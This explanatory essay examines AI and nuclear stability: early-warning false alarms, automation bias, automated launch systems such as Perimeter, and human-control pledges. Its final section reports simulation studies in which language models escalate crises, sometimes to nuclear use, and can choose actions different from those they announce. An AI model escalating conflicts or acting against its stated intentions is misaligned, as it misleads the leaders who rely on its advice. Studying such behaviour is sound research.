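A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position if it fights later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that states may do this if they believe that artificial general intelligence would let its owner dominate them. The danger is greatest if the leader can't credibly promise not to use it to dominate others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination, but a government that mistakenly believed it would could still go to war.

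Whether a government should act to protect its deterrent depends as much on the harm that acting would cause as on its fear of losing the deterrent. Suppose it rates that loss as a harm of 100 and is sure that acting now would prevent it. If acting means a war with a harm of 60, the government should act only if it thinks the chance of losing its deterrent is above 60 per cent. If it could use sabotage instead, with a harm of only 5, any chance above 5 per cent is enough. A nuclear war might have a harm of nearly 100, so only near-certainty of losing the deterrent could justify one.

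Preventive sabotage is therefore much more likely than preventive nuclear war. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, while life under a rival's superior AI is hard to picture and might not be so bad. But sabotage can escalate if the victim retaliates, and desperate governments sometimes miscalculate. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly desperate.

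China might also not care much about coming second. It could let American companies do the expensive research, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to use faster. It would then have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to attack them. This strategy is more attractive when the gap is eight months rather than several years, and safer if China's nuclear forces can survive while it catches up.

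Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AI makes one more likely to succeed, because few political goals would be worth the risk. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A government that would never start a nuclear war to avoid losing its deterrent in five years might start one if it thought its deterrent was already gone and it had only minutes to act.

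## Does AI reduce or add to false alarms?

If a frightened government fired its nuclear weapons, it would probably do so within minutes of a report from its early-warning system, and such reports have been wrong before. AI could help officers recognise false alarms sooner, but it could also produce ones that are harder to recognise.

### From launch to order

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Hays (2026) estimates in *On the Precipice* that the United States might have as little as 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by such missiles, and only minutes if a submarine fired from nearby. Pimpale's figure for a submarine close to the coast is under 10 minutes.

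Satellites with infrared sensors would probably detect a missile attack first, from the heat of the rocket engines. Ground radars would pick up the missiles later, as they rose above the horizon. American procedure calls for evidence from independent kinds of sensor, a rule known as dual phenomenology, because a false sign of a launch in infrared data is unlikely to appear on radar as well.

Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, would assess the data and state how confident they were that the attack was real. Meanwhile, commanders would join a series of secure conference calls, starting with calls to assess the warning. If the evidence held up, they would discuss responses with the president in a missile attack conference, then oversee the sending of orders in a final conference.

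The president can choose from prepared plans, which a military aide carries in a briefcase. He proves his identity with codes from a card, and the Pentagon's command centre sends a short encrypted order over several radio and satellite links. At least two people must act together to carry out the order. Nobody can disable a land-based missile once it has left its silo.

The United States does not disclose whether it would launch before enemy warheads landed. Hays writes that U.S. plans include elements of launching on warning, launching after the first explosions and waiting until the attack is over. A false alarm is most dangerous with launching on warning, because no explosion would have confirmed the attack.

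### When the warning was wrong

In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, a memo to President Jimmy Carter, national security adviser Brzezinski (1978) reported that American warning systems had produced seven false alarms between 1960 and March 1978. NORAD reported "no" confidence in the warning each time, but the false alarm record worsened over the next few years.

On 9 November 1979, American screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one matched the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at several command posts, which looked like confirmation, but NORAD's computers had sent them all the same false data. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President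 Carter that the system was designed to pass on warnings automatically.

The reported missiles came from a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack and had got into the live system. The satellites and radars had detected no launches, and after eight minutes NORAD concluded that the alarm was false.

In June 1980, a worn-out computer chip produced false warnings twice in four days. After the second, some bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Again the fault was in the computers, not the sensors. During one of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, an aide, William Odom, phoned Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) dates the call to November 1979,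 but Odom wrote about monitoring a warning conference on the night of 3 June 1980, so the call may have come then.

In 1983 a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported one American missile and then four more, because sunlight was reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if he had trusted the system. This may overstate the danger, since Petrov couldn't order a launch and his superiors would also have heard from the radar crews. But if he had reported an attack, they would have had less time to find the mistake.

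In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from Norway on a path like that of a missile fired from an American submarine. Officers activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to authorise retaliation. Within minutes, further tracking showed the rocket was heading away from Russia. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crew.

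Smaller scares also set off conference calls. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile, the National Security Archive reports. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the possible tracks for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

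According to a memo that Time quotes, Brown told Carter in 1980 that the automated parts of the system might mislead people "from time to time", but that there was no chance of anyone taking an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data. People caught the error in every case described here, which is encouraging, but if human checks failed one time in five, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of a dozen successes in a row. False alarms can also frighten the other side. The National Security Archive reports that the Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the alarm of November 1979.

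### What AI does in warning today

Computers have filtered warning data since the Cold War. The radars that the United States began using in 1960 used automatic processing to separate missiles from clutter, and by the 1970s its satellites could automatically recognise the heat of a missile's exhaust. Engineers wrote the rules for these systems, whereas machine-learning software works out its own rules from examples, which can make its mistakes harder to predict or explain.

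Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Shanahan, a retired American general who ran military AI programmes, considers its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. The US Air Force alone has over 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. For example, AI might mislabel a truck in a satellite image as a missile launcher, and an analyst might include the label in a report that reaches a president who doesn't know AI was involved.

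Officials have gone slightly further than Shanahan. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which operates American nuclear forces, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also saw opportunities to adopt it in the "nuclear systems architecture", and promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Hays notes that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI at the critical points in this process. His examples from warning and missile defence are fairly modest. Engineers are exploring whether AI can tell missiles from space debris and reflected sunlight, and the Missile Defense Agency has tried using it to identify missile trajectories.

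More recent accounts conflict. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to integrate AI into nuclear command, but he names no system. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon is less interested in nuclear uses of AI than in using it for planning, intelligence and office work. Their example of progress in nuclear uses is cybersecurity. Their account seems more accurate for the United States because it fits the specific projects that officials have described. There is too little public evidence to judge Kimball's claim about Russia and China.

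That could change. In June 2026, Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026).

### Which errors could AI catch?

AI could combine reports from several sensors faster than people can. Hays thinks that clearer data could give more officials more time to confer. AI would probably have helped most in 1983, because satellites record sunlight on clouds every day, giving engineers plenty of real examples for training software to recognize harmless reflections. In 1995, software might have matched the rocket to Norway's notice if someone had entered the notice into the system.

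The 1979 alarm would have been much harder for AI to recognize as false. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that engineers have to train warning software on simulated large nuclear attacks because nobody has recordings of a real one. The false data in 1979 was a simulated attack, so software trained on similar simulations might well have classified it as real, and with great confidence.

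The software may also encounter something its training didn't include, such as a new type of rocket or an unusual cloud pattern seen by a new satellite. A person may realise that the case is strange, but a machine-learning system often assigns it to the nearest familiar category, and the confidence it reports may be no lower than usual. An enemy could create such cases deliberately.

The United States is now adding many smaller warning satellites, which will be harder for an enemy to destroy than a few large ones. Hays notes that some of the new networks, including commercial ones, have not gone through the strict certification that older warning satellites have, so someone has to decide how much weight to give their data. AI is an obvious tool for combining so many sources of uneven quality, but if all the data passes through the same software, a single flaw could affect all of it.

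### How much does an alarm prove?

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Let *p* be the chance, before any alarm, that an attack is under way. Let *d* be the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it raises an alarm when there is none. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

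Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 0.1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on a day without one. In 10,000 such days there would be, on average, one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about ten false alarms. Only about one alarm in 11, or 9 per cent, would be real.

The false-alarm rate in this example is realistic. A 0.1 per cent chance per day means one false alarm every 2.7 years, and Brzezinski's seven in 18 years average one every 2.6 years. The chance of attack is probably too high for peacetime, since it implies a nuclear attack every 27 years on average. If the true chance is one in a million per day, only 0.1 per cent of alarms are real.

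A second sensor changes the result greatly if, as in the table, it is as accurate as the first and the two sensors' errors are independent.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | If the second sensor agrees | If the second sensor detects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

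In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. A single alarm that they would have dismissed in peacetime would then seem 91 per cent likely to be real. But a crisis can make false alarms more common, because rivals move their missiles and officers look harder for signs of attack. If the false-alarm rate rose fivefold, that likelihood would fall to 67 per cent. Leaders could also mistakenly count the alarm twice, by letting it convince them that the crisis is worse than they thought and then treating it as separate evidence of an attack.

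Adding a second sensor helps more than improving the software on one. If AI cut false alarms by 90 per cent, the chance that an alarm was real in the 1-in-10,000 case would rise from 9 per cent to about 50. Without that improvement, an independent second sensor would raise the chance from 9 per cent to 99 if it agreed, and lower it to 0.1 if it detected nothing.

AI could also make the second sensor less useful as a check on the first. Suppose the same model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, and when it wrongly detects an attack in one, it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly detecting it in the other. Two alarms would mean a real attack only about 50 per cent of the time, but officers who believed the sensors were independent would think the figure was 99 per cent. Separate models may not solve this if engineers trained both on the same simulations. It is probably safest to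 let officers see what each sensor reported before software combines the data, since that is how NORAD exposed the false alarm in 1979.

It would also be hard to prove that AI had reduced false alarms this much. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.01 per cent a day, engineers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They could test the software faster by running old sensor data through it, but this would not show how it handled faults that had never occurred.

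Warnings are far less likely to be right if AI tries to predict attacks before they begin. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the United States is adding AI to systems meant to predict launches, as part of a doctrine called "left of launch". Exercises can look like preparations for an attack, so false alarms would be common. If the chance that an attack was being prepared on a given day was 1 in 10,000, and a system detected 90 per cent of real preparations but wrongly reported an attack on 5 per cent of ordinary days, only about 0.2 per cent of its warnings would be right. A leader who acted on one would be striking first, almost certainly against a country that wasn't about to attack.

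### Would officers still question the machine?

Petrov's decision depended on his willingness to believe the computer was wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubts, could make such decisions less common.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse at monitoring than those without the aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice when it was wrong, even though their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

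Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. They found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to trust it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it. This suggests that a short introductory course for officers could do more harm than good, and that officers need enough practice with the software to see it fail.

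Neither experiment tested nuclear warning crews, who train for years and know about past false alarms. But trained military crews can also trust automated systems too much. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq, partly because they were overconfident in the system's identification of targets.

People can also make the opposite mistake and disregard a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, believed it was diving towards them. Hays uses the case to warn about automation that shortens the time for decisions, but better software would not have helped a crew that misread accurate data because it expected an attack. Officers who distrusted a good AI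 system for nuclear warning might similarly ignore it when it correctly classified an alarm as false.

Automation bias can cancel out the benefit of a better warning system. If an old system produces 100 false alarms and officers catch 90, ten get through. If a new system produces only 25, but officers trust it more and catch just half, 12 or 13 get through. At that catch rate, the new system would have to cut false alarms by more than 80 per cent to let fewer through than the old one. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard if the reviewer has no independent information and has learned that the software is almost always right.

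### Where would the saved time go?

AI can speed up the assessment of a warning, but the missile's flight time still limits how long leaders have to respond. Suppose that detection and assessment take five minutes, and that sending and carrying out an order takes another five. This leaves 20 minutes for a decision if a missile launched from far away takes half an hour to arrive, and none if a missile from a nearby submarine takes ten minutes. If AI halved the time needed for detection and assessment, it would add two and a half minutes in each case. That is a small gain in the first case, but in the second it would be all the time the president had to decide.

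A few extra minutes would be most valuable if leaders used them to wait for a second sensor. In the 1-in-10,000 example, the chance of a real attack after a single alarm would stay at 9 per cent however long a leader deliberated. A radar report would raise it to 99 per cent if the radar also detected an attack, or lower it to 0.1 per cent if it did not.

Rivals may cancel out any extra decision time that AI gives a defender. Missiles that fly lower or submarines that patrol closer would give less warning, whatever software the defender had. Admiral Richard Correll, who now leads Strategic Command, said in August 2026 that AI could help adversaries attack computer networks or choose targets faster, leaving less time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. If AI also speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing their command centres before they can respond,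 and prepare to launch sooner.

Planners on the president's own side could also use up the extra time. Hays describes software that could simulate an enemy's reactions during a crisis and suggest options that advisers had missed. This might help over several days, but in a ten-minute emergency the president could spend the extra time reading a longer list of ways to retaliate. Kimball worries that such lists would leave out more creative solutions. Some delays are also useful, and Hays notes that American engineers designed the electronic locks on nuclear weapons to slow down their use and give people a last chance to intervene.

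How long leaders can deliberate depends more on whether they think they must fire before the warheads land than on how fast their software is. If the United States trusts its submarines to survive, its president can wait until something explodes before responding to even a convincing alarm. He would then have the full flight time and much better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI. North Korea has a small arsenal and more reason to worry that it will lose its weapons if it waits, so it might use the minutes AI saved to launch earlier.

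## Will states let machines launch nuclear weapons?

An attacker who kills a country's leaders, or cuts them off from their forces, may escape retaliation even if most of the country's missiles survive. A state that fears this could arrange for a machine to retaliate in its leaders' place. Automation would remove this reason to attack, because retaliation would no longer depend on the leaders.

The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that AI could make the fear worse by speeding up conventional war. A state losing such a war might also automate its nuclear weapons to make its threats to use them more believable. Dictators have a further motive, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Officers who secretly oppose the regime might refuse to launch, and software would leave fewer people in a position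 to refuse.

States can automate parts of a nuclear launch and still leave the decision to a person. During the Cold War, America's Emergency Action Message system automatically delivered the launch order to distant commanders once a person had activated it. A fully automated system would also determine whether the conditions for a launch existed and, if they did, fire.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

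The closest known example is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its link to the leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. In most accounts, it would also have fired rockets that broadcast the launch order to missile crews.

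Experts disagree about exactly how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It is usually described as semi-automatic, because a person had to activate it and an officer in the bunker still had to act. That officer might not have been much of a safeguard, because he would have had little reason to hesitate if the sensors reported nuclear explosions and communication from Moscow had stopped.

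Perimeter was safer in one respect than a system that fires on warning. The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 could not have triggered it, because nothing had exploded. If the sensors wrongly report an explosion on one day in 10,000, and the link to the leadership independently fails on one day in 1,000, the two faults coincide about once in 27,000 years. But the faults might not be independent, since an earthquake could both disturb the sensors and cut the cables. If the link were down during one false report in ten, they would coincide about once in 270 years.

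Such a system might even make leaders less hasty, because a leader who trusts it to retaliate after his death can wait to see whether a warning of attack is real.

### Does America need a Dead Hand?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". In their view, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave less and less time to respond to a first strike. An enemy might therefore hope to cripple American nuclear command before the president could order retaliation, and a system certain to respond would remove that hope.

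Surviving submarines are little use if nobody can send them an order. But a president can delegate launch authority to people instead of a machine, as presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. Delegating to people risks unauthorised use, but an officer can notice that something about an attack doesn't make sense.

This would be harder for software because, like warning software, it would have to learn from simulations, which reflect engineers' assumptions about the enemy. The Soviet Union had this problem with VRYAN, a computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Its operators mainly gave it data that confirmed their suspicions, and Schwartz and Horowitz write that the resulting bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

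Even researchers who favour other nuclear uses of AI tend to oppose automated launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, for example, think AI could improve early warning and help verify arms control, but insist that accountable people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The system would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on American command is 1 in 1,000 per year, and automation would deter half of such attacks. It would prevent one war every 2,000 years on average, so to do more good than harm it must start wars by mistake less often than that. To be 95 per cent confident of this, engineers would need about 6,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. They could simulate those years much faster, but the simulations would be based on the same assumptions as the software about what an attack looks like. If a rival had a similar system,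 a mistaken launch by either side could also trigger a launch by the other.

The case for an American Dead Hand therefore seems weak. If the problem is that an attack might cut off the president, the United States could protect the people who can give orders and add more ways to send them.

### Are automated threats more believable?

Automation could also help a state threaten others. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver knows he can no longer swerve. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain a similar advantage.

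Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, which the same participants read next, he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. About half read that Putin would make the final decision. The rest read that AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

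The second survey was a harder test because it no longer stated outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The third survey used this milder wording with members of Parliament, who each saw both explicit threats in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left Putin in control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
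|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did Russian nuclear use seem more likely if NATO intervened? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Were participants less willing to intervene? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 9 points |
| Did accidental nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia, compared with 11 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide. An explicit nuclear threat of either kind raised the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon to 56 per cent, from 35 per cent after the vague warning.

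The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer was in control, yet they were less willing to intervene against the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down. The difference might also be due to chance, since a gap of nine percentage points is only about ten MPs and the average shift was 0.18 on a seven-point scale.

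The experiments show that automation could make a threat somewhat more frightening, but they probably overstate its value to a real government. Participants knew from the scenario that the system existed and was on. A real leader would have to convince enemies of this, and they would suspect a bluff, because bluffing offers some of the same benefits without the danger. A leader who can secretly switch the system off hasn't really given up control, but one who can't might be unable to stop a war after the enemy has backed down.

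### Who would be tempted?

Horowitz theorizes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that expects to be able to retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable system, while one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders may accept the risk.

The United States fits this theory. It has a strong submarine force, and its officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the most sensitive parts of nuclear command. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers, said he wanted the new B-21 to have a crew, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed weapons. Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers, and Russia's Poseidon underwater drone would have no crew to notice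 a mistake.

But Russia is also the theory's biggest problem, because it has the largest nuclear arsenal. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies heavily on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. This is plausible, but it is different from doubting its ability to launch a second strike. It also doesn't easily explain Perimeter, since the Soviet Union had an enormous arsenal.

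The theory works better if confidence in a second strike includes confidence that command will survive. The Soviet Union could have trusted its missiles to survive and still feared that nobody would be alive to launch them. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces to reduce the temptation to automate. If the main fear is the loss of leaders, better communications and protected deputies may reduce that temptation more than extra missiles would.

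Horowitz names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as vulnerable states that might be tempted to let machines launch nuclear weapons. Pakistan, however, has until now stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so no computer could launch them until people had put the two together. This suggests that a vulnerable state may worry more about accidents or theft than about a slow response. North Korea seems a better candidate, since it has a small arsenal and a dictator who may not trust his officers, but there is little public evidence about its plans. Nobody can properly test the theory yet, because there are only nine nuclear states and one known semi-automatic system.

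Horowitz also expects the danger to be greatest when a technology is new and people trust it more than they should. Accidents may then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. During the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones already available. With more experience, people's trust should better match the technology's actual performance. A state is therefore most likely to automate too much if it is frightened during the early period of overconfidence.

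### Promises to keep humans in control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar promise in a joint paper with the United States on responsible nuclear practices, submitted to that year's review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because these promises cover the information behind a decision, they apply to early warning as well as to the launch.

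China joined them in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). An official Chinese summary included the same point. This was the first such statement by the two countries, but it was narrower than the earlier promises because it mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it set out no further talks.

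China's promise is another partial exception to Horowitz's theory. China was still building up its forces, apparently to secure its second strike, so under the theory it should have been more reluctant than the United States to rule out automation. Schwartz and Horowitz list only China, France, Britain and the United States, not Russia, as having made such commitments.

States without nuclear weapons then tried to extend these promises. Mexico proposed the draft that became UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that could independently start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

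The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

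Britain, France and the United States objected that the resolution ignored the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, according to RSIS, a Singaporean research school. The resolution does mention benefits, but only for disarmament and risk reduction. China abstained for similar reasons. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan said the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how states manage and disclose those systems.

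These votes are poor evidence that anyone plans to automate a launch, since three of the opponents had already promised not to. RSIS thinks the nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their behaviour. The United States also opposed a more general resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it now feared "centralized control over a critical technology". Britain and France did not vote against the more general resolution, so their objection seems to have been specifically about nuclear command.

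The Assembly put the subject back on its agenda for 2026. At a UN debate that October, the Indian delegate Manish Tewari endorsed "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India had abstained on the resolution, so it too seems more willing to accept the principle than the Assembly's version of it.

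The most recent promise is also the vaguest. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed, according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes no mention of nuclear weapons, though a nuclear attack would surely count as a major operation.

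VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency said only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how much human involvement is enough.

| Promise or demand | Who made it | What people should control or take part in |
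|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | United States, China, according to Bessent | Major military operations |

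### What would count as human control?

These promises might require little. A person switched on the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, and an officer would have launched the missiles, so the Soviet Union could arguably have agreed to the Biden–Xi statement without changing the system. A government might even claim that a fully automatic system complies, because a leader made the decision when he activated it.

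A stricter rule would require a person to approve each launch after an attack seems to have begun. That person would need time to think, the power to refuse, and some evidence that had not passed through the same software. Otherwise automation bias could make approval a formality. The Biden–Xi wording would allow AI to detect the attack, judge it to be real, recommend a response and tell the president he had four minutes left, as long as he gave the order. The American wording of 2022 is better because it also covers the actions that inform his decision.

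It also matters what the system does when nobody responds. Suppose officers fail to reply in time to one alarm in ten. If the system launches unless someone objects, at least one false alarm in ten will start a war. If it launches only when someone approves, a missed reply can't start a war, but one real attack in ten will go unanswered. A state that fears losing its leaders will be tempted to treat silence as consent, because it expects silence after a successful attack.

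### Could anyone check?

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a state was keeping its promise, because they could not directly see how much autonomy a system had. Inspectors could visit a command centre and see officers at every desk, but a software setting might allow the system to launch without them. The state could also change the software after the inspectors left. It would be very unlikely to share the code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. Schwartz and Horowitz think it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to verify compliance with a ban on automated launch.

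They still favour a binding agreement and want its members to write the ban into their own laws, because a law would be harder to reverse than a president's policy. They also suggest that states threaten sanctions against anyone found to be building such a system. Spies or intercepted messages might reveal one even if inspectors could not.

A ban on automated launch also depends less on verification than a limit on missiles does. A state that secretly keeps extra missiles may gain an advantage over a rival that complies, but secretly automating launch adds a risk of accidental war and frightens no one until the state reveals it. The state would therefore have to break its promise openly to use the system for blackmail. The ban would be weakest against a government that automated in secret because it was desperate to ensure it could retaliate.

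Where a state stores its warheads is better evidence of whether a machine could launch them than its software is. If the warheads are kilometres from their missiles, people have to move and fit them before any launch, and other states have some chance of noticing. China, India and Pakistan store most or all of their warheads this way. China may be giving up some of this protection by moving toward launch on warning, which works only if the warheads are already on the missiles.

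## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

A leader who keeps sole authority to launch nuclear weapons may still get advice from a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The model could summarise intelligence, predict a rival's next move or draft the leader's options. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, writes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that models are starting to support human strategists, though nobody is handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT. In 2023 the Pentagon was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict.

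Even a language model that only advises leaders, rather than acting alone, could end up making the decision in practice. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that leaders with a great deal of complex information to take in may come to follow the model's advice with little thought, a form of automation bias.

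### The first experiments

Rivera and colleagues put one language model in charge of eight fictional countries at once. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose actions for every country from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and a second model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and scored the actions by severity. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began peacefully.

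All five models escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even from a peaceful start. They built up their armed forces in response to each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The prompts said that the actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, so being told it was a game can't explain why the models escalated.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China. The simulation had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and on whether the researchers asked it to write out the players' discussion or just state their decision. The written discussions contained little real exchange between the players,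 and the models couldn't reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds.

### Payne's tournament

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested much newer models in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led Alpha and Beta, fictional superpowers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 warheads, while Beta had 347 and a much larger army.

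On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained "territory", and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

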